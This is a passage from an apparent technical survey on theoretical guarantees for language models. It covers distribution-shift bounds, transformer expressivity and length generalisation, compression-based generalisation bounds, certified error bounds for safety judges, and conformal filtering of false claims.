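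In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues developed a selective classifier, which can abstain on individual inputs. If the family of possible rules has finite VC dimension and contains a perfect rule, the method guarantees a low error rate on target inputs from any distribution and a low abstention rate on source inputs. It does not limit abstention in the target domain, so the classifier can abstain on every input there.

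Adam Klivans and colleagues introduced another approach in 2024, called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner gets labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either accepts the target domain and outputs a rule or rejects the domain as a whole. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard definition, in which two conditions must hold with high probability:

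- If the learner accepts, its target error is at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any rule in the family.
- If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

One such learner first fits a rule h to the source data. In each domain, it then multiplies h's answers by products of a few input features and averages the results. It rejects if any of these averages differs too much between the domains. This works for families in which every rule lies between two simple polynomials that nearly coincide on the source. If the averages match, no rule in the family disagrees with h much more often in the target than in the source, as the proof of a transfer bound requires.

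Acceptance certifies only the target inputs, not their labels. If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs but every label is reversed, the learner must accept, and its rule may be wrong almost every time. The guarantee still holds because λ is then 1. The second condition is also weak. It requires acceptance only when the input distributions are the same, so a learner that rejected every real shift, even harmless ones, would satisfy it.

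### Shift multiaccuracy

Stavropoulos proposes a stricter standard based on the shift multiaccuracy error of the learner's predictor h. This error is the largest value, over all rules f in the family, of the share of target inputs on which f and h disagree minus f's source error. It depends only on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

For the rule h* that achieves λ, the definition implies that h and h* disagree on at most err_S(h*) of target inputs, plus the shift multiaccuracy error. Adding err_T(h*) gives a bound on the target error of h:

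err_T(h) ≤ λ + shift multiaccuracy error.

A learner that accepts only when this quantity is at most ε has a target error of at most λ + ε, so the bound no longer includes opt. If the two domains are identical and the best rule errs 5% of the time, λ is 10%. The older definition then allows an error of 15% + ε, compared with 10% + ε under the new one.

The rule with threshold 0.5 in the earlier example has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0.5, because the rule that labels everything negative disagrees with it on the whole target domain but has a source error of only 0.5. A predictor that labels each target input positive with probability 0.75 lowers this error to 0.25, the minimum for this problem, so its target error is at most λ + 0.25, whatever the target labels are. In World A, where λ is zero, its target error is exactly 0.25. This bound is more informative than a bound of 1, but a learner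 with ε = 0.05 would still have to reject.

Guarantees of this type take a long time to compute. The running time is roughly d, the number of input features, raised to the power shown in the table. A half-space is a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as a simple spam filter does with word counts. A polynomial threshold replaces the weighted sum with a polynomial of degree q. Both the upper and lower bounds omit constants and logarithms. The lower bounds apply to algorithms that use the data only through averages, as many common methods do.

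| Rules | Source inputs | Exponent that is enough | Exponent that is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | Gaussian or uniform random bits | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Intersections and unions of k half-spaces | Gaussian | k⁶/ε² | log k + 1/ε |
| Polynomial thresholds in k dimensions | Gaussian | q⁶k⁵/ε⁴ | q²/ε |

By these formulas, 10²⁰⁰ steps are enough for half-spaces with 100 features and ε = 0.1, and at least 10²⁰ are necessary. Stavropoulos lists a few other families the method covers, including some simple logical circuits. The target inputs can have any distribution, but the source inputs need a known, well-behaved one, such as the Gaussian.

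### Applying the bounds to a language model

The bounds in this section concern yes/no labels or numerical predictions, while a chatbot writes text in reply to open questions. Applying the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to a chatbot would first require defining the source and target domains as distributions of questions with correct answers. The target could be the questions a hospital's staff ask in a year. The source is harder to define, because a model learns from web text, human ratings and reinforcement learning, and only some of this consists of questions with answers. The answers to many questions also change over time, so the covariate shift assumption would fail unless the date were part of the question.

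The proof also needs a definition of disagreement under which two answers that each agree with a third also agree with each other. Saying that two answers agree if both could be true doesn't meet this requirement, because "in the 1960s" would agree with both "in 1962" and "in 1968", which disagree with each other. Saying that answers agree only if they have the same meaning would meet it, but a correct, vaguer answer would then count as an error.

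Under those definitions, the divergence would probably be too large for the bound to be useful. A neural network can easily distinguish medical questions from legal ones, so ½d would be close to 1 for a family of rules rich enough to describe a language model. The model might still do well on medical questions, but the bound would not guarantee it.

A small λ would not be enough either. Some network of the same size could answer nearly all of the hospital's questions correctly, including those about facts that appear nowhere in the training data, such as birthdays the text never mentions. But the training data cannot identify that network, just as the source labels could not identify the right interval in World A or World B. For these absent facts, the missing-mass problem arises again when the domain changes.

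A chatbot's "I don't know" is most like an abstention by a selective classifier, which decides separately for each question whether to answer. To apply the selective classifier's guarantee to a chatbot, a developer would need a family of models that has manageable VC dimension and includes one with no errors, and a way to find where the models that fit the training data disagree. Sampling several answers from one model, as in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA safeguard, reveals some disagreement but does not search the whole family. The model can give the same wrong answer every time, even if another model that fits the training data equally well would answer differently.

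## For which tasks do theorems settle what a transformer can do?

For tasks with exact definitions, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets balance, a theorem can establish that a certain type of model must fail, or that it will keep working on inputs unlike those in its training data. Transfer bounds are hard to apply to a hospital chatbot, partly because nobody can list in advance every question the staff will ask.

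Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose half of its prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and the other half are the same except that they begin with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model uses only the words "out of", so it must give each ending the same probability in both cases. If it writes "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the "She" prompts and q on the "He" prompts, which averages one half. More training data can't reduce this error, because the pronoun is not one of the two words the model uses.

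Letter-counting errors look similar but have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3, which miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is the better model for this task. But no theorem implies that V3 had to fail, because a network could store the number of Ds in each token and add them up. V3 more likely failed because its training had not produced such a method.

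Zhao distinguishes what a network can represent from what training finds. The trigram model cannot represent a solution, and V3's training probably didn't find one. A deployed system can also run code, such as a one-line program that counts letters perfectly.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer that answers immediately sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a theorem based on this observation by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates may count, for example by outputting 1 when at least half of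 their inputs are 1.

The theorem covers transformers that store each number in roughly log n bits, where n is the input length. A fixed number of gate layers can carry out the arithmetic of one transformer layer, so the whole transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate steps lead to the same limit.

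Suppose a prompt lists a series of rearrangements of five cups and asks for the final order. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If it does, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. This limit may not matter for inputs of ordinary length, because repeatedly combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs reduces 1,000 of them to one in ten rounds, and large models have dozens of layers.

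Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a limit for a single transformer layer without relying on any conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the teacher and the landlord of each of n people, with every teacher and landlord chosen at random from those same n people, and then asks for the landlord of Alice's teacher.

1. The answer comes out at the last position of the prompt, which uses attention to collect a summary of the earlier tokens.
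2. Within one layer, the summary of the landlord list cannot depend on who Alice's teacher is, because that fact stands elsewhere in the prompt and no earlier layer has combined the two.
3. The same summary must therefore work for every possible teacher, so it has to encode the whole landlord list. That takes n log₂ n bits.
4. A layer with H attention heads, each of which passes on d numbers and a total weight at p bits each, can transmit only H(d + 1)p bits.

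With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer transmits about 66,000 bits. The landlord list needs more bits than this once it covers about 5,400 people, and beyond that size the layer must sometimes be wrong. A second layer could look up the landlord after the first had found the teacher. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to deeper networks by treating each layer as one round of communication and composing a longer chain of functions.

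### What intermediate steps add

When a model writes a token, the token becomes part of its input, and the next pass can build on it using all the layers again. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after each rearrangement, so each pass only has to update the latest order. It can likewise write "Alice's teacher is Bob" and then look up Bob's landlord.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it may take on an input of length n. The table combines these results with the limits for no steps and for unlimited steps.

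| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with very little memory, a class relatively close to TC⁰ |
| About n | Every regular language, including the cup problem |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in time that grows no faster than some power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

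*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with the result for P as well. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that about T steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou show that a single layer needs more steps to follow a long chain of functions as the problem grows, with the number of steps growing at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size.

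The limits in the table also apply to learning, since a model can't learn what it can't represent. But a model may not learn the abilities in the table. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, their constructions show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

### Computationally hard tasks

Some exactly defined problems take too long to solve even with many intermediate steps. Alongside their diagonal theorems, Xu and colleagues list tasks on which every model that runs in polynomial time must fail. They say all existing language models run in polynomial time.

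| Task | Source of the difficulty | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet | There are 2ⁿ strings | None |
| Decide whether some of n given integers add up to a target (subset sum) | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Decide whether a logical formula can be made true (satisfiability) | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Decide a statement of Presburger arithmetic | Worst-case time of at least 2^(2^(cn)) for some c > 0 | None |

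NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The conjecture P ≠ NP implies that no such method exists. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but if it were false, polynomial-time models could in principle solve both NP-complete tasks in the table.

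Unlike the diagonal theorems, these results concern fixed truths, but they are still worst-case results. P ≠ NP implies that a fast program for subset sum must be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't imply that those inputs are common. With 100 positive integers below 1,000, every possible total is below 100,000, so a program can go through the integers one at a time and mark which totals it can reach, in at most about 10 million updates. The problem becomes hard when the integers are very long. Listing strings is hard only because the output is long. With a two-letter alphabet, a chatbot could write out all 1,024 strings of ten letters, but no machine could write out all of the roughly 10³⁰ strings of 100 letters.

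A deployed model can pass a formula to a dedicated satisfiability solver. The solver faces the same worst-case limits, so it may run out of time on a hard formula, but it can then report that it found no answer instead of guessing. If it does find a solution, a quick check confirms it. The hardness of the problem therefore limits how many formulas the system can solve, while wrong answers have other causes, such as a model translating the user's question into the wrong formula. Xu and colleagues, whose definition counts even an abstention as a hallucination, advise people to scrutinise models' answers about mathematics and logic. That advice is sensible, but their table doesn't show that such answers are usually wrong.

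### Transfer from short inputs to long ones

Length generalisation means that a model trained on short inputs also works on longer ones. The distribution shift is extreme because the long inputs never occur in the source domain, so importance weighting has no examples of them to reweight. A guarantee is still possible when the task is exactly defined.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, study an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner starts with the transformers that can read n tokens and that match the target task perfectly on every input up to length n/2. It picks one of these that is nearly as simple as possible, with a penalty for large parameters, extra layers and attention between distant positions. They prove that once n is large enough, the chosen transformer will be right on all inputs up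 to length n, provided that a single "limit transformer" can perform the task at every length. A limit transformer can use positions only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, or through a fixed distance, such as "the previous token".

The proof resembles the one for finite collections of languages. The complexity penalty leaves the learner with only finitely many underlying algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

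Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to find out which tasks qualify. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's. Any task that a C-RASP program can solve has a limit transformer.

| Task | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|
| Does the string contain more a's than b's? | Yes |
| Do brackets of one type balance? | Yes |
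| Copy a string in which no symbol repeats | Yes |
| Copy any string | No |
| Add two n-digit numbers | No |
| Is the number of 1s even? (parity) | No |
| Is the last symbol other than "e" a "b"? | No |

Copying is harder when symbols repeat. If none do, the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and copy the one that follows. With repeats, it has to keep track of its place. Huang and colleagues prove that when a limit transformer processes an input made of two halves of length N, the information it needs from the first half to process the second fits into a number of bits proportional to log N. Checking whether the second half is an exact copy of the first takes a number of bits proportional to N, so a limit transformer can't do it for long strings.

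To test the predictions, the researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and evaluated them on inputs of 101 to 150. Across eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, the models generalised where a C-RASP program existed and otherwise failed. The agreement is impressive, although the researchers chose training settings that worked well up to length 100, which gave the models some help beyond length 50. All the tasks lie in TC⁰, so the limit on a single pass could not have been used to predict which ones would fail. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a transformer may represent a task outside C-RASP at any one length, but needs more layers or larger parameters as the length grows. A learner biased towards simple solutions is then unlikely to find a method that works at all lengths.

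### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify the length at which generalisation begins. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first numerical bounds for transformers with one or two layers. For one layer, a training length proportional to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε²

is enough for an error of about ε at any length. Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between attention scores, L the size of the parameters, Δ the period of the repeating pattern, s the number of different tokens and τ the range of local attention. The proof constructs, for any long string, a short one with nearly the same proportions of each token. Two transformers that agree on short strings must then nearly agree on the long one.

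The factor s⁶ alone is about 10²⁸ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the bound is useless for a real language model. In experiments on small artificial tasks, the error on long inputs levelled off at a lower value when the training inputs were longer and at a higher value when the task was more complex. Both trends agree with the theory, but the experiments didn't test the exponents.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that, for more general two-layer transformers, no program can compute a sufficient training length from the transformer's size. For any equation in whole numbers, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts only strings encoding a solution. If the smallest solution is very large, this program rejects all short strings, as would a program that rejects everything. A computable training length would therefore let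 a computer decide whether any such equation has a solution by testing every string up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich's work on Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no program can decide this. The two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues is consistent with this result because it covers only networks whose output changes gradually with their input.

The impossibility result no longer holds if the transformer also rounds numbers inside its attention calculation. A sufficient length then exists, but it can be exponential in the size of the network. For example, a transformer with 16-bit numbers can detect whether a string has at least 65,536 a's, and no shorter string distinguishes it from a transformer that always answers "no".

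Worst cases like this one don't mean that typical tasks need such long inputs. Yang and colleagues mention experiments in which models trained on inputs up to length 40 worked up to length 500 before their performance declined. They also describe earlier work in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones, whereas training on 30-digit numbers was enough for adding 60-digit ones. Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover addition, so a model can generalise usefully without a guarantee that it will do so at every length.

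The number of training examples matters too. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the error on long random strings by a constant divided by N × a(K), where N is the number of examples and K is the maximum training length. Here a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s, where C is a threshold that depends on the network and s is again the number of different tokens. Their proof represents the comparison of the learned and true transformers as a machine that moves through a chain of states and never returns to an earlier one. A string is informative if it reaches the end of its chain, where any disagreement between the two transformers will have shown up.

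For s = 2 and C = 20, a(K) is zero below length 20, so shorter examples give no assurance, however many there are. a(K) is about one in a million at length 20 and 0.56 at length 40, so doubling the length from 20 to 40 cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 590,000.

Henry and colleagues trained transformers on three families of tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Longer training strings reduced the number of examples needed, often sharply, but the size of the learning network mattered less than the bound suggests. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet give realistic estimates for particular models, because its constants depend on how many different values the network's numbers can take.

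### Do longer chains of reasoning still work?

A model that has learned to reason in 30 steps may need 60 on a longer problem. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, show that requiring a model to generalise to longer reasoning removes much of the computational power that intermediate steps add. If the reasoning uses a fixed set of symbols and each step has a C-RASP program, the final answers stay within TC⁰. On tasks outside TC⁰, the idealised learner will fail for some ways of extending the test length. A transformer with enough steps can represent every problem in P, but the guarantee of length generalisation covers far fewer.

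The obstacles are finding the right earlier item and knowing which of its recorded values is the latest. Kraus and colleagues overcome the first with signposts, a unique label for each position. They overcome the second by recording changes such as "0 → 1" instead of bare values, so the model can work out the current value by counting changes. With an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any computer program at all lengths.

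Small transformers were trained on problems up to length 30 and tested on problems up to length 60. On parity, recording changes let the models generalise to twice the training length, while an ordinary format failed. On a version of the cup problem, signposts extended good performance to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved it further. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on problems up to length 30. The same model can therefore succeed or fail at the same task depending on the format of its reasoning.

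### Linear regression from examples in a prompt

Length is only one kind of shift. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett, 2023) analyses a transformer that learns a new rule from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow a linear rule, such as y = 3x, and then a new x whose y the model must predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt. The model has one layer with a simplified form of attention. The theorem proves that an idealised version of gradient descent, started from a suitable point, trains this model to the best parameters.

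With a single input variable, the trained model's prediction is

ŷ = x × (average of xᵢyᵢ over the examples) / ((1 + 2/N)v),

where N is the number of examples in each training prompt and v is the average of x² in training. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, divides by the average of x² in the current prompt instead. The table uses N = 100 and v = 1 and assumes a long prompt.

| New prompt | Prediction | Correct answer |
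|---|---|---|
| y = 3x, new x = 2, examples as in training | 5.9 | 6 |
| Steeper rule: y = 30x | 58.8 | 60 |
| Larger new input: x = 20 | 58.8 | 60 |
| Example inputs twice as large | 23.5 | 6 |

The model still predicts correctly when given a new rule or an unusual new input, because both scale the prediction by the right amount. It fails when the example inputs change, because the average of xᵢyᵢ quadruples while the divisor stays the same. This change is covariate shift, since the rule y = 3x still holds.

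Training on prompts with varied input distributions didn't fix the problem in the one-layer model, which still learned a fixed divisor. Larger transformers with standard attention were more robust in Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's experiments, so the failure is not a general limit of transformers. A chatbot that ran a least-squares routine would get all four cases right if it copied the numbers correctly and recognised that the rule was linear.

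## Can a model in use be given a numerical error guarantee?

Most of the bounds so far either become useless when someone enters realistic numbers or apply only to idealised networks. A usable number for an actual language model has to come from measuring that model, and the simplest way to do so is to test it on fresh examples. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the choice of n test examples,

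true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)).

If a chatbot gets 5% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions wrong, its true error rate is at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence. The size and design of the model do not affect this bound. But the bound holds only if the developer finalizes the model before the test, draws the questions from the distribution the model will face in use, and has someone check the answers.

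Training data are far more plentiful than checked answers, and for next-word prediction the text itself supplies the right answer. But a model may have memorised its training data, so its error there can be much lower than on new text, and compression bounds correct for this difference.

### Paying for the choice of a model

For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t to e^(−2mt²), where m is the number of examples. Training picks a model after seeing the examples, so the limit must hold for every model that training could have picked. The PAC proof for finite families handled this by adding up the same failure probability for every rule. A compression bound instead gives a larger share of the allowed failure probability to models with short descriptions. A model that takes L bits to describe gets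 the share 2^(−L)δ′. As long as no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ′. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to a model's share and solving for t gives

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ′))/(2m)).

For a network with 124 million parameters of 16 bits each, trained on 10 million documents, the added term is about 8.3, or 830 percentage points. It would fall to 10 points only if the whole network could be described in about 36 kilobytes.

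Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, came close enough to that to get the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. (Bounds that don't are called vacuous.) They started from random parameters, which a short seed can reproduce, and trained only a small set of numbers that determined the changes to those parameters. Only those numbers had to go into the description. The loss −log p̂ has no upper limit, so they mixed a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction to keep any token's probability from getting near zero.

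The resulting model, which has 124 million parameters, picks the wrong next token at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Because of the compression, it often wrote ungrammatical sentences and had a loss of 10.5 bits per token on held-out text. A normally trained version had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its error bound was vacuous.

### Bounds for models that people use

Counting documents wastes data, because a document may contain thousands of tokens. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences average zero whatever the preceding text is, so a similar inequality holds with m equal to the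 number of tokens.

With 1.2 trillion tokens, ordinary compression was enough. Lotfi and colleagues used published versions of Meta's open Llama 2 models that store each parameter in about 2 bits.

| Model | Upper bound on wrong next tokens | Upper bound on loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 47.9% | 4.51 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 58.3% | 6.39 |
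| Random guessing | 99.99% | 14.97 |

The largest model fits the text best but has the worst bound. By the formula above, its description adds about 20 percentage points to the bound, compared with about 6 for the smallest model.

The main term in the earlier bound grows with √C, where C is the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved a bound that takes account of how much the loss varies from token to token. Its main term grows with C, which is smaller than √C when C is below 1. They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest model because it didn't compress properly.

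They also work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The bound then allows the loss on new tokens to exceed the training loss by about 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so for a training loss of 2 nats it guarantees a loss of at most 3.8. The model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5% on the training text, and the bound guarantees only about 2.2% on new tokens, compared with 0.002% for random guessing.

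The newest method describes how a model learned instead of listing its parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) has a "student" network generate candidate batches of text. A rule based on a "teacher" network, which was trained on real data, selects the batch the student trains on. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record the selections. Each selection takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is small when the two networks already agree. The total came to about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy, and they improve as models grow. They apply only to the student, so the teacher, which was trained in the ordinary way, has no guarantee.

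### Next-token loss and false statements

None of these numbers limits how often a model states falsehoods. One reason is that a false statement may hardly change the loss. Suppose a 1,000-token biography contains one birthday, written as a single token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gets the birthday wrong 364 times out of 365, but its average loss is only 0.006 nats higher than if it knew the date. The bound allows 1.8 nats, about 300 times as much.

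Even a perfect bound on a model's prediction error would not rule out falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala argue that a model that predicts text as well as its training data allow still makes false statements about facts missing from those data.

The token-level bounds also cover only the contexts in the sampled text. They apply if someone keeps each context and draws the next token again. Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't extend to different contexts, though they found that an estimate of the bounded quantity correlated closely with GPT-2 models' performance on other tasks. A chatbot's context includes the user's question and the chatbot's own earlier words, which need not occur in the sample. Post-training takes the chatbot further from the sampled text, and the chat versions of Llama 2 had looser bounds than the base models. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a bound on the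 quality of generated text might be more relevant than one on next-token loss.

### Certificates for safety judges

A compression bound is more useful when the measured error is the error that matters. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the error of judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. PAC-Bayes bounds compare a learner's result to a "prior" fixed before the data is seen. For a single model, that comparison reduces to the length of the model's description, as above.

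The judges were five existing safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Because their developers had trained them before Lamb and colleagues drew their labelled examples, the description only had to cover the changes that further training made. In the most compact version, training adjusts one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, at 2 bits per number plus 16 bits for a common scale, the main part of the description takes 80 bits, or ten bytes. By the simple formula, 80 bits and 792 examples add about 19 percentage points to the training error. (Lamb and colleagues use a more refined inequality and include a few further bits.)

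The table gives the range over the five judges, using the tightest certificate for each. All bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Error on test data | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds for the compact judges, computed from the training data, are within two percentage points of the test error. Standard LoRA training gave vacuous bounds on every dataset because describing its models took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. However, the compact judges had error rates on BeaverTails 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges, so a developer who wants a non-vacuous bound has to accept a less accurate model.

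Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge assigns and the outcome. On BeaverTails these bounds are 0.129 to 0.160. On Egida they are 0.307 to 0.337, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering 50%.

Holding out about 10% of the data for an ordinary test gave a tighter bound than the certificate on the two smallest datasets, and about 1% was enough on Aegis. With the certificate, every labelled example can also be used for training, an advantage that matters most when labels are scarce.

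The certified error is disagreement with the dataset's safety labels, and it counts a false alarm the same as a missed danger. The certificate applies only if the judge sees responses from the same model, with the same settings and kinds of prompts. If any of these change, the developer has to compute a new certificate from new labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues treat distribution shift as out of scope.

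### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a developer choose the error rate in advance, whereas the bounds above give a rate that the developer has to accept. The method uses held-out labelled examples to find a threshold that achieves the chosen rate.

The only assumption is that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Suppose we have n old examples and one new one, each with a different numerical score. The new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1). When it is, it is no higher than the k-th lowest old score.

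To succeed with probability at least 1 − α, the developer sets k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and uses the k-th lowest old score as the threshold. The rounding adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the success rate. The argument does not depend on how the model works or what the score means.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply this to a model's written answers.

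1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence score. In the best version, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of them that contain the claim.
3. For a set of calibration questions, people check which claims are true.
4. The score of a whole answer is the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims, which is the score of its most confident false claim.
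5. The conformal rule picks a threshold from these scores. For a new question, the program deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions and claims score between 0 and 1. The most confident false claims in the nine answers score

0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.90.

For a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.71. Suppose the model writes that Ada Lovelace was born in London (0.95), was born in 1815 (0.85), had three children (0.75) and died in Bath (0.40). The program deletes the last claim, which is false, and keeps the other three. For a target of 90%, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.90, so the program keeps only the claim about London and also deletes the true claims about her birth year and children. For a target of 95%, k would be 10, but there are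 only nine scores, so the program has to delete everything. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration questions.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are worthless. With random scores, false claims would often score high, so the threshold would rise until it removed almost every claim. Better scores let the method keep more true claims, with the same guarantee.

### How much of an answer survives

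Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier checks. An answer counted as correct only if all its remaining claims were factual or a matter of opinion. The figures below are approximate.

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Claims deleted |
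|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | half |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so a newer model would probably have fewer claims removed at the same target. The paper also tests a weaker standard that allows a fraction of the remaining claims to be false, but it kept few additional claims.

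Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves, the average success rate closely matched the target. The rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each half had only 25 questions. A developer has just one calibration set, which may produce a success rate well below the target. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that with c calibration examples, the success rate is at most √(ln(2/δ′)/(2c)) below the target, with probability at least 1 − δ′. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 4.3 percentage points.

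Deletion is a form of abstention, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. This can make the guarantee misleading. If the program empties 60% of all answers and half of the rest contain a false claim, it meets an 80% target, but a user who gets a non-empty answer has a 50% chance that it is fully correct.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, how often those were correct, and whether they still contained enough to answer the question. They gave each model a reference text sufficient to answer the question, and tested open models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters on the same three kinds of question. At high targets, the filter often left answers that were empty or useless. Small programs that check whether the reference text supports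 a claim scored claims as well as language models or better, using less than a hundredth of the computation. They note that the filter can only remove statements, so it can't repair an answer that lacked the necessary information.

Deleting claims separately is also a problem in a chain of reasoning, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such chains.

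### Averages and subgroups

The conformal guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's questions are about famous people and 10% are about obscure ones. If the filtered answers are fully correct 87% of the time for famous people and 17% of the time for obscure ones, the overall rate is 80%, which meets a target of 80%. Someone who asks only about obscure people would still get a false claim in 83% of answers.

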